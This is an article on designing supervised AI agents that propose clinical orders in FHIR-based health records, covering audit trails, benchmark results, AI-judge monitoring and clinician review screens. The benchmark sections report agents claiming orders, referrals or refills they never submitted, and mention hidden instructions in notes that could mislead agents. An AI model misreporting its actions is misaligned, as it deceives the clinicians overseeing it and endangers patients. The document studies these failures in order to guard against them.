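The write token is also weaker than a confirmation token. According to the project's wiki, HealthClaw signs each token, includes a random number in it and sets it to expire after five minutes. The token works for only one organisation, but the wiki describes no link to a clinician, a proposal or a dose. If nothing else checked the content, a token obtained for a 40 mEq dose would also allow a 400 mEq dose to be written.

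The wiki lists ten types of FHIR resource that trigger the 428 response. The list includes MedicationRequest, so the potassium order would need the header. It omits ServiceRequest, so the proxy would accept a laboratory order with only a write token. It also omits messages and appointments. The wiki describes a version with 12 tools, while Vestel's article reports 29, so a builder should check the current code before relying on either source.

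If a gate lets doctors confirm several orders on one screen, the server should compile its own list of the orders that need an answer. CareAgents, a consumer app built on HealthClaw, does this for intake forms, on which patients confirm each medication and allergy separately. When a patient submits the form, the server determines which items needed an answer, so an altered request cannot skip one.

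### What to record

In FHIR, a Provenance resource describes who or what produced a record entry, when, and from which sources. An AuditEvent logs an event, such as a read, a commit or a refusal. When the server refused the 400 mEq dose, it created no order for a Provenance resource to describe, so only an AuditEvent can record the attempt.

If Dr Lee reviews the new result and rejects the potassium order, the AuditEvents will show that too. If the laboratory had never filed the 5.2 and the order had gone through, the backend should have kept the following:

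| What to keep | Where | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | A label on the order | "Artificial Intelligence asserted" |
| The AI system | Provenance, as author | The agent's name, model and version |
| The reviewer | Provenance, as a second agent with the role of verifier | Dr Lee, 9:12 |
| The AI's inputs | Provenance, as sources | The 3.1 result, the other data the agent read, and the prompt |
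| The content shown | A stored document linked to the Provenance | The summary that Dr Lee confirmed, with the order's version and hash |
| Every attempt | AuditEvents | The proposal, the review, the confirmation, each refusal and the commit |

(FHIR uses the word "agent" for any person, organisation or device that took part, so Dr Lee is an agent in this sense too.)

Most of these fields follow HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to marking data that AI has produced or changed. It is still a working draft and not an authorised publication. Every resource that AI has influenced must carry the code AIAST as a label. HL7 made the label mandatory recently, after balloting a version that let software choose between the label and a Provenance resource.

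The guide makes Provenance optional, but a hospital in supervised mode should require it. The label doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the output, so an order that Dr Lee checked looks the same as one that no human saw. The guide's list of what to record covers the model, the prompts, the data and the people involved, but it doesn't mention the screen the reviewer saw, so a builder has to add that. Without a record of that screen, an investigator can establish that Dr Lee confirmed the order but not whether the summary showed the right dose.

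Recording the model and prompt helps when one of them turns out to be faulty. HL7 gives the example of a model that is found to have produced dangerous output. If the Provenance resources for everything the model wrote point to a single entry for that model, the hospital can search for those writes and find the patients they may have affected. This works only if each new version of the model gets its own entry.

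Prompts and summaries contain patient data, so they need the same protection as the rest of the chart. Vestel recommends keeping this data out of the audit log so that a hospital can hand the log to a reviewer. A hospital can do both if its AuditEvents hold only identifiers and hashes, and the documents they refer to stay behind the EHR's access controls. Fire Arrow also suggests giving everything that follows from a tool call the same identifier, which would let an investigator trace the potassium order from Dr Lee's request to the EHR.

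The backend should save its audit entry before it sends an order and add the outcome afterwards. HealthClaw's developers found a bug in which a failed audit entry undid the write it belonged to, but the proxy still reported success. If this had happened to the potassium order, Dr Lee would have believed that the patient was getting the dose. A FHIR transaction can save the order and its Provenance together or not at all, but HL7 doesn't expect every server to support transactions.

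An audit log also has to resist later changes. HealthClaw's software will not alter or delete its audit entries, but a database administrator could still do so directly. *ClinGuard* includes the hash of each entry in the next one, so a later edit breaks the chain. Someone with enough access could still delete the latest entries or replace the whole chain, so it is a good idea to keep a copy on a system that other people control.

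### A German implementation

*German Practice Management FHIR Profiles* (2026), a draft guide from the software company cognovis, sets out this kind of record-keeping for outpatient practices in Germany. It includes fields for the human reviewer and the time of the review, and it treats the AI's suggestion and the doctor's confirmation as separate events, each with its own Provenance resource. In one example, a language model suggests a diagnosis at 10:15 and a practitioner confirms it at 10:20. The second Provenance resource points to the exact version that the practitioner reviewed. Any entry that came from a suggestion must also identify its source.

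HL7's main example puts the AI author and the human verifier in one Provenance resource. One resource is more compact, but separate resources preserve the order of events and show what the doctor changed, so they suit a confirmation gate better. The German example needs one change because it saves the suggestion as the first version of the diagnosis, whereas a gated proposal stays outside the EHR until the commit. The backend would have to store the original proposal as a document and link to it.

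Malte Sussdorff of cognovis described the working system in Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026). The system runs in two practices with about ten doctors. Software transcribes speech, replaces identifying details and passes the text to a language model, which suggests FHIR resources. A doctor approves them, and the system saves them with their Provenance. Sussdorff estimated that the work took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation. The company started from its own product and guide, so a hospital with an older EHR would probably need longer. The account gives no figures on how often the doctors corrected a suggestion.

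In August 2026 Sussdorff was also adding the AIAST label, to support a small "AI assisted" marker beside each affected field. Clicking the marker opens the full Provenance. A doctor who takes over the patient's care could then see that a diagnosis began as a model's suggestion and who confirmed it.

HL7's guide doesn't yet cover chains of AI systems in which one model's output becomes another's input. The German system already has such a chain, so cognovis saves the transcript as a separate resource with its own Provenance. If the transcription turned "fifteen" into "fifty", an investigator could find the mistake in the transcript instead of blaming the model that read it.

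## What agents get wrong, and checks that run before the clinician's review

A confirmation gate can ensure that the EHR receives exactly the potassium order Dr Lee confirmed, but 40 mEq may still be the wrong dose. The doctor still has to find the agent's mistakes. How hard this is depends on how often the agent's proposals are wrong and what the errors look like. Software can catch some errors before the review, so fewer reach the doctor.

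### How good proposed orders are now

Agents do well on short tasks. In one MedAgentBench task, the agent looks up a patient's magnesium level and orders a replacement dose if it is low. The benchmark's second version kept the same record system but gave the agent worked examples, a memory and tools that build the web requests, which the model previously had to write itself. With these changes, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, completed 91% of the tasks, according to *Same Patient, Different Order*.

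Models from mid-2026 score about the same. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.0% for the paper's own healthcare model. Before its healthcare training, that model often chose the right action but wrote an order that the server rejected because a required field was missing, a code was wrong, or the contents didn't match the request.

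Longer tasks are much harder. Stanford researchers adapted the 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* (May 2026) from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. In one task, a patient whose body makes too little cortisol reports worsening fatigue. The agent has to find the current hydrocortisone dose and recent results, decide whether the dose is adequate, order a cardiology referral and write a plan. The test server carries out the agent's writes, and the graders check what it holds afterwards. Three models appear in both sets of results:

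| Model | MedAgentBench (short tasks) | PhysicianBench (long tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks in *PhysicianBench*, the best score of the 12 models. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and there are about seven per task, so this score doesn't mean that more than half of GPT-5.5's orders were wrong. If failures were independent, an agent that passed each checkpoint 90% of the time would complete only about half the tasks.

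The types of failure matter more to a reviewing doctor. Across the 12 models, about half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning. In a comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both models rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion and more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the chart, for example by saying a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug that the chart listed.

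Another 19% of the failures concerned actions. Most commonly, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. A doctor who signed such a note could easily believe, for example, that a referral had gone out.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at prescriptions. In a sandboxed EHR, its agent, MIRA, worked through 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests, making a diagnosis and prescribing treatment. On 311 of the cases, it diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians with the same information and tools.

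A physician checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions, for 56 patients, field by field. The number in the dose was correct in 97.6% of them, the unit in 98.3% and the route in 97%, so 11 prescriptions had the wrong number and 15 had the wrong route. In a separate safety review of 56 patients, the physician found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. But with so few patients, the review could have missed a problem that affects up to about 5% of patients.

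MIRA ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. Even so, Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start with narrow tasks under explicit physician review.

It is hard to say how well the newest models write orders. The *PhysicianBench* leaderboard listed none of them in June 2026, and the more recent results come from neighbouring tasks:

- Vals AI's *MedScribe* (2026) tests clinical paperwork. Claude Opus 5.5 led in November with 91.4%.
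- *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tests work with clinical data, such as reading scans and auditing records. The best agent, which also used Opus 5.5, completed 57.3% of the tasks.
- Scale Labs tested 16 agent systems on investigations of patient records. The best reached the right answer in 76.1% of cases. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when an answer counted only if the investigation behind it was also sound.

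### The same request can produce different orders

A score from one attempt per task doesn't show whether the agent would do the same thing again. *Same Patient, Different Order*, from September 2026, tested this by repeating each task five times with identical inputs and comparing the orders. It ran two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 50 MedAgentBench tasks that can involve a write. Each model ran at a temperature of 0.05, which allows almost no randomness in its output, and at 0.7, which allows much more, for a total of 1,000 runs.

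| Number of tasks | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run placed an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| The orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Runs sent orders to different server addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Runs differed in a code, value, dose or analyte | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

With Llama at 0.7, orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks that led to an order. In 28 of them, the clinical content changed, including the analyte (the substance or quantity that a test measures). One task was to record a blood pressure of 118/77. Llama filed "118/77" as the systolic pressure in one run, 118 as the diastolic pressure in another and 77 as the diastolic pressure in a third. Only the third entry is correct, and it omits the systolic pressure.

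The benchmark's score hid much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs were marked as failures although the agent had done different things from run to run.

These weak agents passed only 18% to 31% of their runs. The study shows that such agents fail inconsistently, but no task had five passing runs with different clinical content, so it doesn't show the same inconsistency in a strong agent's successes. *PhysicianBench* suggests that stronger models vary too, because GPT-5.5 completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt but only 28% on all three attempts.

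Setting the temperature to zero makes the output more consistent but doesn't guarantee that it will be identical. When the study's server processed several requests together, as a busy hospital's server would, the wording changed in 4 of 12 tests at temperature zero. A builder could also run the agent twice and warn the doctor if the orders differ. This doubles the cost and doesn't catch an error that appears in both orders.

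**Success messages for orders that a server would reject.** In some runs, Llama sent an order to the server's general address instead of the one for service requests. When the study sent an identical order to both addresses on the benchmark's own server software, the service-request address created the order and the general address rejected it with an error.

During the benchmark, the agent gets a success message in both cases, because MedAgentBench never sends the agent's writes to a server that could reject them. So the agent has no reason to correct the address and try again.

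A grader that reads only the transcript could make the same mistake unless it applies every rule that the server would. The grader in this study did not make it, since none of the 251 passing runs had used an address that the server would refuse. In supervised mode the backend chooses the address, which removes this error, but a proposing tool that accepts any well-formed message would mislead the agent in the same way.

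### Testing AI judges with planted errors

A second language model, called an AI judge, can read what the agent did and flag mistakes. Ghafouri (2026) measured how well this works in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* by planting errors in MedAgentBench runs. The November study started from 193 correct runs, some of them scripted, and made 416 faulty copies with one error each. Six open-weight models judged the faulty and correct runs separately. Ghafouri also built a rule-based checker, which compares each run with the full patient record.

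| Planted error | Runs | Found by the checker | Found by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit, such as mg instead of mEq | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Decision that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value that differs from the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
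| Action claimed but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Detection rates alone can mislead, because a judge that flags every run catches every error. Ghafouri therefore used paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0, while one that flags 90% of the faulty runs and 10% of the originals scores 0.8.

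The score depended mostly on how much of the run the judges could read. The ranges below cover different instructions to the judges.

| Material given to the judge | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 54–56% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 39–44% |
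| Also the EHR's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.69 | 6–8% |

A judge given only the agent's statement "I have ordered potassium" cannot check whether the agent looked up the potassium level first. The tool calls show the lookup, but the EHR's response is needed to check that the level was low. Adding the agent's reasoning to the judge's input did not improve results overall, and it reduced discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. A builder should therefore give the judge the EHR's responses but not the agent's reasoning.

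Even with all the material, the six judges had false-alarm rates ranging from 1% to 14%. A doctor with 60 proposals a day would see anywhere from one false warning every two days to about eight a day. Real errors may also be rare. If 1% of proposals were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% were faulty, 63% would be.

Medical training didn't make the judge model safer in this study. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general version missed none. Nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study didn't test the strongest commercial models as judges.

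### The 97% figure and its missing false alarms

The checker and the judges have different weaknesses. The checker missed every wrong code, but the judges' majority vote caught them all. Together, the two methods caught 97% of the planted errors.

The remaining 3%, about 12 runs, must all be misreported values, because for every other type of error, one of the two methods caught every case. Roughly a fifth of the misreported values therefore got past both methods. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine that the judge gave despite acknowledging that the reported value contradicted the record.

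The combination's false-alarm rate is unknown. The study included only correct runs that had passed the checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on them. The study gives false-alarm rates for individual judges but not for their majority vote. When Ghafouri ran the checker on all 1,260 original agent runs, 25% broke at least one rule. Many of those runs contained real mistakes, and the study doesn't report how many of the checker's objections were wrong.

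The 97% is also probably higher than a hospital would achieve, because the same researcher defined the errors and wrote the checker, each faulty run had only one error, and the tasks were short.

### An ordered set of checks

These results suggest seven checks that the backend can run between the agent's proposal and the doctor's review. Exact rules come first because they are fast and give the same answer every time. Order also matters because the backend can't look up a dose limit without a valid drug code, and an allergy check is useless if it reads the wrong patient's allergies.

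1. **Format and codes.** The order must have every required field, and each code must exist. Some FHIR servers can also validate an order without saving it. This check catches the rejected writes that Chen and colleagues describe. MIRA's tools prevented many of them by letting the model choose only from lists of valid codes, but a valid code can still be for the wrong test.
2. **Patient.** The order must name the session's patient, and so must every result that the agent used. Otherwise, an order for the right patient could depend on someone else's potassium level.
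3. **Dose and unit.** The backend compares the dose with the hospital's limits for that drug, route and patient, and accepts only the units that the hospital uses for the drug. This stops 400 mEq of potassium, and also 40 mg in place of 40 mEq. Ghafouri's checker missed most of the unit errors, so a list of permitted units would be an easy improvement.
4. **Interactions, allergies and duplicates.** The hospital's existing drug database can usually do this. None of the eight planted error types was an interaction or an allergy conflict, so the 97% says nothing about them.
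5. **Required results.** The laboratory result that justifies the order must exist, be recent enough and support the decision. MedAgentBench's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped this step, because the final order happened to be right. The same habit could harm the next patient, whose potassium might be high.
6. **Claims against actions.** The backend compares the agent's message and draft note with the stored tool calls, results and proposals. If the note says that the agent prepared a cardiology referral, a proposal for one must exist. If the message gives a potassium of 3.1, so must the record.
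7. **AI judge.** The judge reads the doctor's request, the tool calls, the EHR's responses and the proposal. It is most useful for valid but wrong codes, such as an order for a CT scan of the chest when the doctor asked for the abdomen.

The sixth check is still necessary with strong models, though less so than with weak ones. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 1,200 conversations each with simulated patients. The weakest model often reported appointments or refills that it had never requested. The strongest models never claimed to have completed a task without calling a tool, but some passed on a tool's result without comparing it with the request. For example, a scheduling tool might return the nearest free slot, and the agent would confirm it even though the patient had asked for another time.

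Checking claims in free text is also less exact than checking a dose, because software first has to find the claims and may need another language model to do it. Where possible, the backend should insert laboratory values directly from the record so that the agent cannot misreport them.

The response to a failed check should depend on the check. An order with a missing field or the wrong patient can go back to the agent with an explanation. The backend should limit the number of retries and keep each failed version, because an agent that can retry indefinitely may eventually submit an order that passes but is still wrong.

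Dose and interaction problems often need a doctor's judgement. The physician who reviewed MIRA's prescriptions found one patient with overlapping orders for two blood thinners, warfarin and enoxaparin, and considered the treatment reasonable. A rule against every such overlap would have blocked it. The backend should pass proposals with these problems to the doctor with a warning, except where the hospital has set an absolute limit.

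The AI judge should be able to add a warning but never cancel one from an earlier check. It reads the same notes and messages as the agent, so hidden instructions in them could mislead both models.

### Errors that pass every check

The most important remaining error is a well-formed order for the wrong treatment. In the cortisol task from *PhysicianBench*, the patient takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day, at the low end of the usual range. Under the grading guide, the agent should connect the patient's symptoms with this low dose. An order that kept the dose at 15 mg would have the right patient, a valid code and a dose within limits, but it would not address the problem that prompted the consultation. An AI judge might detect this error, but the planted errors didn't test whether it could.

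The backend also has nothing to check when the agent omits something entirely, such as a follow-up test it never proposes or mentions. An omission can also weaken other checks, because an interaction check can't warn about a drug that is missing from the patient's medication list. MIRA recorded 95.2% of the medicines that patients were already taking, so it missed about one in twenty.

Smaller numerical errors also get through. The planted dose errors were all tenfold, and the tasks came with dosing rules that gave the correct amount. A hospital's dose limits usually give only a range, so 40 mEq of potassium passes even if the patient should have had 20. If the record is wrong, because a nurse entered another patient's weight or nobody recorded an allergy, every check will compare the order with the wrong facts.

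### Should the doctor see "checks passed"?

A "checks passed" label could save time. If the software has reliably confirmed that the unit is valid and the order has the right patient number, a doctor with 30 seconds for each proposal can use them to consider whether the patient needs the drug at all.

But the label would look the same on a good order and on a well-formed order for the wrong treatment. A tired doctor may read it as "this order is correct" and approve without thinking about the treatment, which the software can't check. Better checks make this more tempting, because the doctor will rarely see an obvious mistake. Removing the label doesn't fully solve the problem, since doctors who know the system flags bad orders may treat the absence of a warning as approval.

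None of these studies showed clinicians the same proposals with and without such a label, so the size of either effect is unknown. The checks are still worth running because they stop some errors whether or not the clinician is paying attention. The label is harder to justify. A specific statement, such as "potassium 3.1 at 9:00, no other active potassium order", is safer than a green tick because it gives the clinician facts to judge.

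The doctor should see the AI judge's warnings, each with the record entry that prompted it, but not its approvals. Most of the judges missed nearly two-thirds of the misreported values, so a judge's approval is weak evidence that the numbers in a proposal are right.

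## Designing the review so that clinicians catch errors

The errors that get past automated checks, such as wrong treatments and omissions, are also hard for doctors to spot. In experiments with deliberately flawed AI output, doctors missed many such errors. A better review screen should help, but most of the evidence on how to build one comes from related tasks, such as diagnosis, or from orders that doctors enter themselves.

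### How many errors doctors miss

Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the experiment closest to supervised mode. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a serious error. The results appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* summarises them. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited.

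In one case, a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Five doctors noticed the mistake. The advice would have been fine for a child with a stomach virus, so a doctor could find the mistake only by rereading the patient's message and reassessing the symptoms.

After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. A hospital therefore can't use reviewers' opinions to determine whether its review works.

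Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The suggestions were error-free for one group and had serious errors inserted for the other. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scored significantly lower, even though about 30% of the participants never consulted ChatGPT. Part of that gap may have arisen because correct advice helped the first group.

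Experience helps more, but wrong suggestions still mislead experienced clinicians. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

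A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same error without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an image-analysis model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the diagnosis made without AI was also wrong, and only the other 12 had gone from right to wrong. Some cases are hard for both the software and the doctor, and a review screen will do little to prevent errors in them.

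It is hard to infer a hospital's error rate from these results. Nearly a quarter of the message drafts and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were flawed, whereas a good agent would make far fewer mistakes. Rarer mistakes could be harder to catch, because doctors who have confirmed 50 correct orders in a row have little reason to study the next one. The researchers who tested the message drafts suspected that their 14 sound drafts had already had this effect.

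Doctors in an experiment, however, have no real patient to worry about. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. This suggests that they read the drafts, but a clinician who softens a draft's tone may still miss a clinical error in it.

Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. At a National Academies workshop in April 2026, the emergency physician John Lee contrasted the official "human in the loop" with a "Physician reviewing in 5 seconds, managing 5 other things" (*AI in Clinical Practice*). Lee was describing working life and did not measure review times, but most people who have watched a busy clinic would find his description plausible.

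### What an attentive review adds

Review is still worth having. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, ran a randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 eye doctors each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. Eight doctors edited drafts from a language model, and nine wrote the documents themselves from a template. The researchers also kept the unedited drafts. Specialists who didn't know which documents were which scored them from 0 to 10:

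| Document | AI draft, edited by a doctor | Doctor alone | AI draft, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Editing therefore improved the drafts by about two points, and the edited letters were better than those doctors wrote alone. For summaries, the advantage over doctors alone was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The drafts came from a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer models would probably write better drafts and leave doctors less to improve.

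The trial was also small, and only one specialist scored each case. It does not contradict the message experiment, because it used an overall score rather than measuring the detection of planted errors, and a letter that deserves an 8 can still contain a wrong dose.

Doctors who edited drafts finished summaries about a minute faster on average and letters about a minute slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. A hospital that buys an agent may therefore have to choose between saving time and getting a thorough review.

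*For the record*, a review of speech software in healthcare, cites evidence of an even larger benefit from checking, with human review cutting clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. For example, a reviewer is more likely to notice a garbled word than a missing allergy.

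### Why a plain Confirm button does little

The best evidence on confirmation itself predates language models. Doctors sometimes place an order in the wrong patient's chart, and Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested two ways to stop them in a randomised trial with 4,028 providers and 901,776 ordering sessions. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes what each group had to do:

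- **Verification alert:** when providers opened the order screen, they saw the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to continue.
- **Identity re-entry:** providers had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.
- **Control:** providers went straight to the order screen.

The alert reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% and re-entry reduced them by about 40%, both compared with the control group. Re-entry added around 6.6 seconds to each session.

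Adelman and colleagues measured wrong-patient orders indirectly, by counting orders that a provider cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. When they checked 223 such events, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. The method misses errors that the provider never noticed, which are the dangerous ones, so the trial can't show whether re-entry prevents those as well as it prevents the errors that providers notice.

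A Confirm button in supervised mode most resembles the alert, but only if the screen shows the patient's identity next to the button. The alert reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by just 16%, even though it contained everything the provider needed to spot the mistake. Typing the initials probably worked better because providers had to find out who the patient was, whereas they could click through the alert without reading it. For a risky drug, a builder could similarly leave the dose blank on the confirmation line and ask the doctor to type it. This is an extrapolation, since the trial concerned the choice of patient and not the dose.

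Requiring typing for every order would take a lot of time. At 6.6 seconds each, the doctor with 60 proposals and 30 minutes would lose more than 6 of those minutes. NEJM Clinician summarises a similar scheme at five emergency departments in New York, where prescribers had to wait 2.5 seconds and confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and each averted error took 1.5 hours of physician time. That may be worthwhile for a chemotherapy order, but it's a poor use of a doctor's time for a routine A1c.

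Prompts also lose their effect when people see too many of them, a problem called alert fatigue. It is familiar from drug warnings, most of which turn out not to matter. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* notes that clinicians frequently ignore or override alerts. Its pilot avoided this by alerting only in a few situations where experts clearly agreed on how to prescribe certain blood thinners. Prescribers changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts, or about a third.

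Confirmation prompts have a much worse ratio. If 2% of an agent's orders are wrong, "yes" is the right answer to 49 out of 50 prompts, and doctors soon learn to answer "yes".

Some information helps clinicians catch errors without interrupting them. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined over 2.5 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient errors when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record, without taking practitioners more time. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of the cancel-and-reorder pattern when the record had a photo. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with photos may have differed in other ways. But a photo takes no extra effort to review, so there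 is little reason to leave it out.

### What to put beside the proposal

Besides the photo, the screen should show the patient's name, age and location, and the results the order depends on. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. A doctor who has to open three other tabs to find the latest potassium may well skip the check.

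*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that sources can also mislead. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When a doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, doctors who judged that no citation supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

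Chanda and colleagues always displayed the citations, so these figures don't show that doctors would do better without them. Doctors who had already come round to the wrong answer may then have seen support for it in the citations. But doctors evidently find a source that seems relevant persuasive whether or not the answer is right.

A patient's own results are easier for a clinician to judge than a passage from a textbook, because the clinician can check whether 3.1 is the latest potassium. They can still support a wrong order, though. A potassium of 3.1 is a reason to give potassium, but it doesn't show whether the patient's kidneys can cope with 40 mEq. The screen therefore needs to show the facts that could count against the order as well as those in favour.

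Pharmacists and doctors should choose these facts in advance for each type of drug. If the agent chose them and had overlooked kidney function, it would leave the kidney result off the screen as well. Writing and maintaining the lists takes work, so a hospital might start with its 20 or 30 riskiest drugs.

**Changes against the current record.** When an order alters an existing treatment, the screen should mark the difference, for example "metformin 500 mg → 1,000 mg twice daily". The doctor can then see what will change without comparing two long medication lists. After an emergency department introduced a related visual aid, unintentional duplicate orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for radiology, but did not change significantly for medications (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019, *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*).

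Highlighting changes doesn't help clinicians notice a change that the agent failed to make. At the April workshop, Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A screen that highlights only changes would not highlight that line, because the patient was already taking the drug.

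The backend can reduce this risk by listing what the doctor asked for next to what the agent prepared. A mismatch such as "Requested: stop tacrolimus. Prepared: nothing" is hard to overlook. This works only if the software interpreted the request correctly, which the scribe in this case did not. If the doctor typed the request, the screen can show the exact words.

An explanation of the agent's reasoning can help the doctor spot a false assumption, such as "the patient has no kidney disease". But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out alone.

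A paragraph of fluent argument is not easy to check. AI judges, too, did no better overall when they could read the agent's reasoning along with the EHR's responses. So the best default is probably to show the facts and put the reasoning behind a link. The reasoning should remain available because a doctor who finds an order puzzling should be able to look up why the agent proposed it, and because the FDA's exemption for decision support depends on the doctor being able to review the basis of a recommendation.

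**A second opinion on the agent.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 AI-trained physicians to work through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers computed the case ratings from the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

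This is the best evidence so far that a warning from other models can direct a doctor's attention. It also somewhat weakens the case against showing a "checks passed" label, because the group with traffic lights did better overall even though some lights could be green. But the trial didn't test green lights separately, so the benefit may have come entirely from the red ones. Half of the recommendations in the trial were also wrong. With a reliable agent, most red lights would be false alarms, and most missed errors would have a green light. Showing warnings without approvals still seems safer.

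### How the doctor should answer

The simplest rule is that an order should count as accepted only when the doctor chooses to accept it. The Confirm box shouldn't be ticked when the screen opens, and pressing Enter shouldn't confirm an order, because a doctor may press it to finish typing a comment. The buttons should also stay in place while new proposals load, so that a click meant for one order doesn't land on another. Together, these measures add a small but real burden of an extra click or two per order.

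Reminding doctors that they are responsible for the result does not appear to improve their accuracy. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 96 physicians to four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten cases, first alone and then after seeing GPT-5.2's answer. Final accuracy was 59.2% in the control group and 59.6% in the group given a statement of full responsibility. It was 49.6% in the group given a statement that divided responsibility equally, although that drop could be due to chance.

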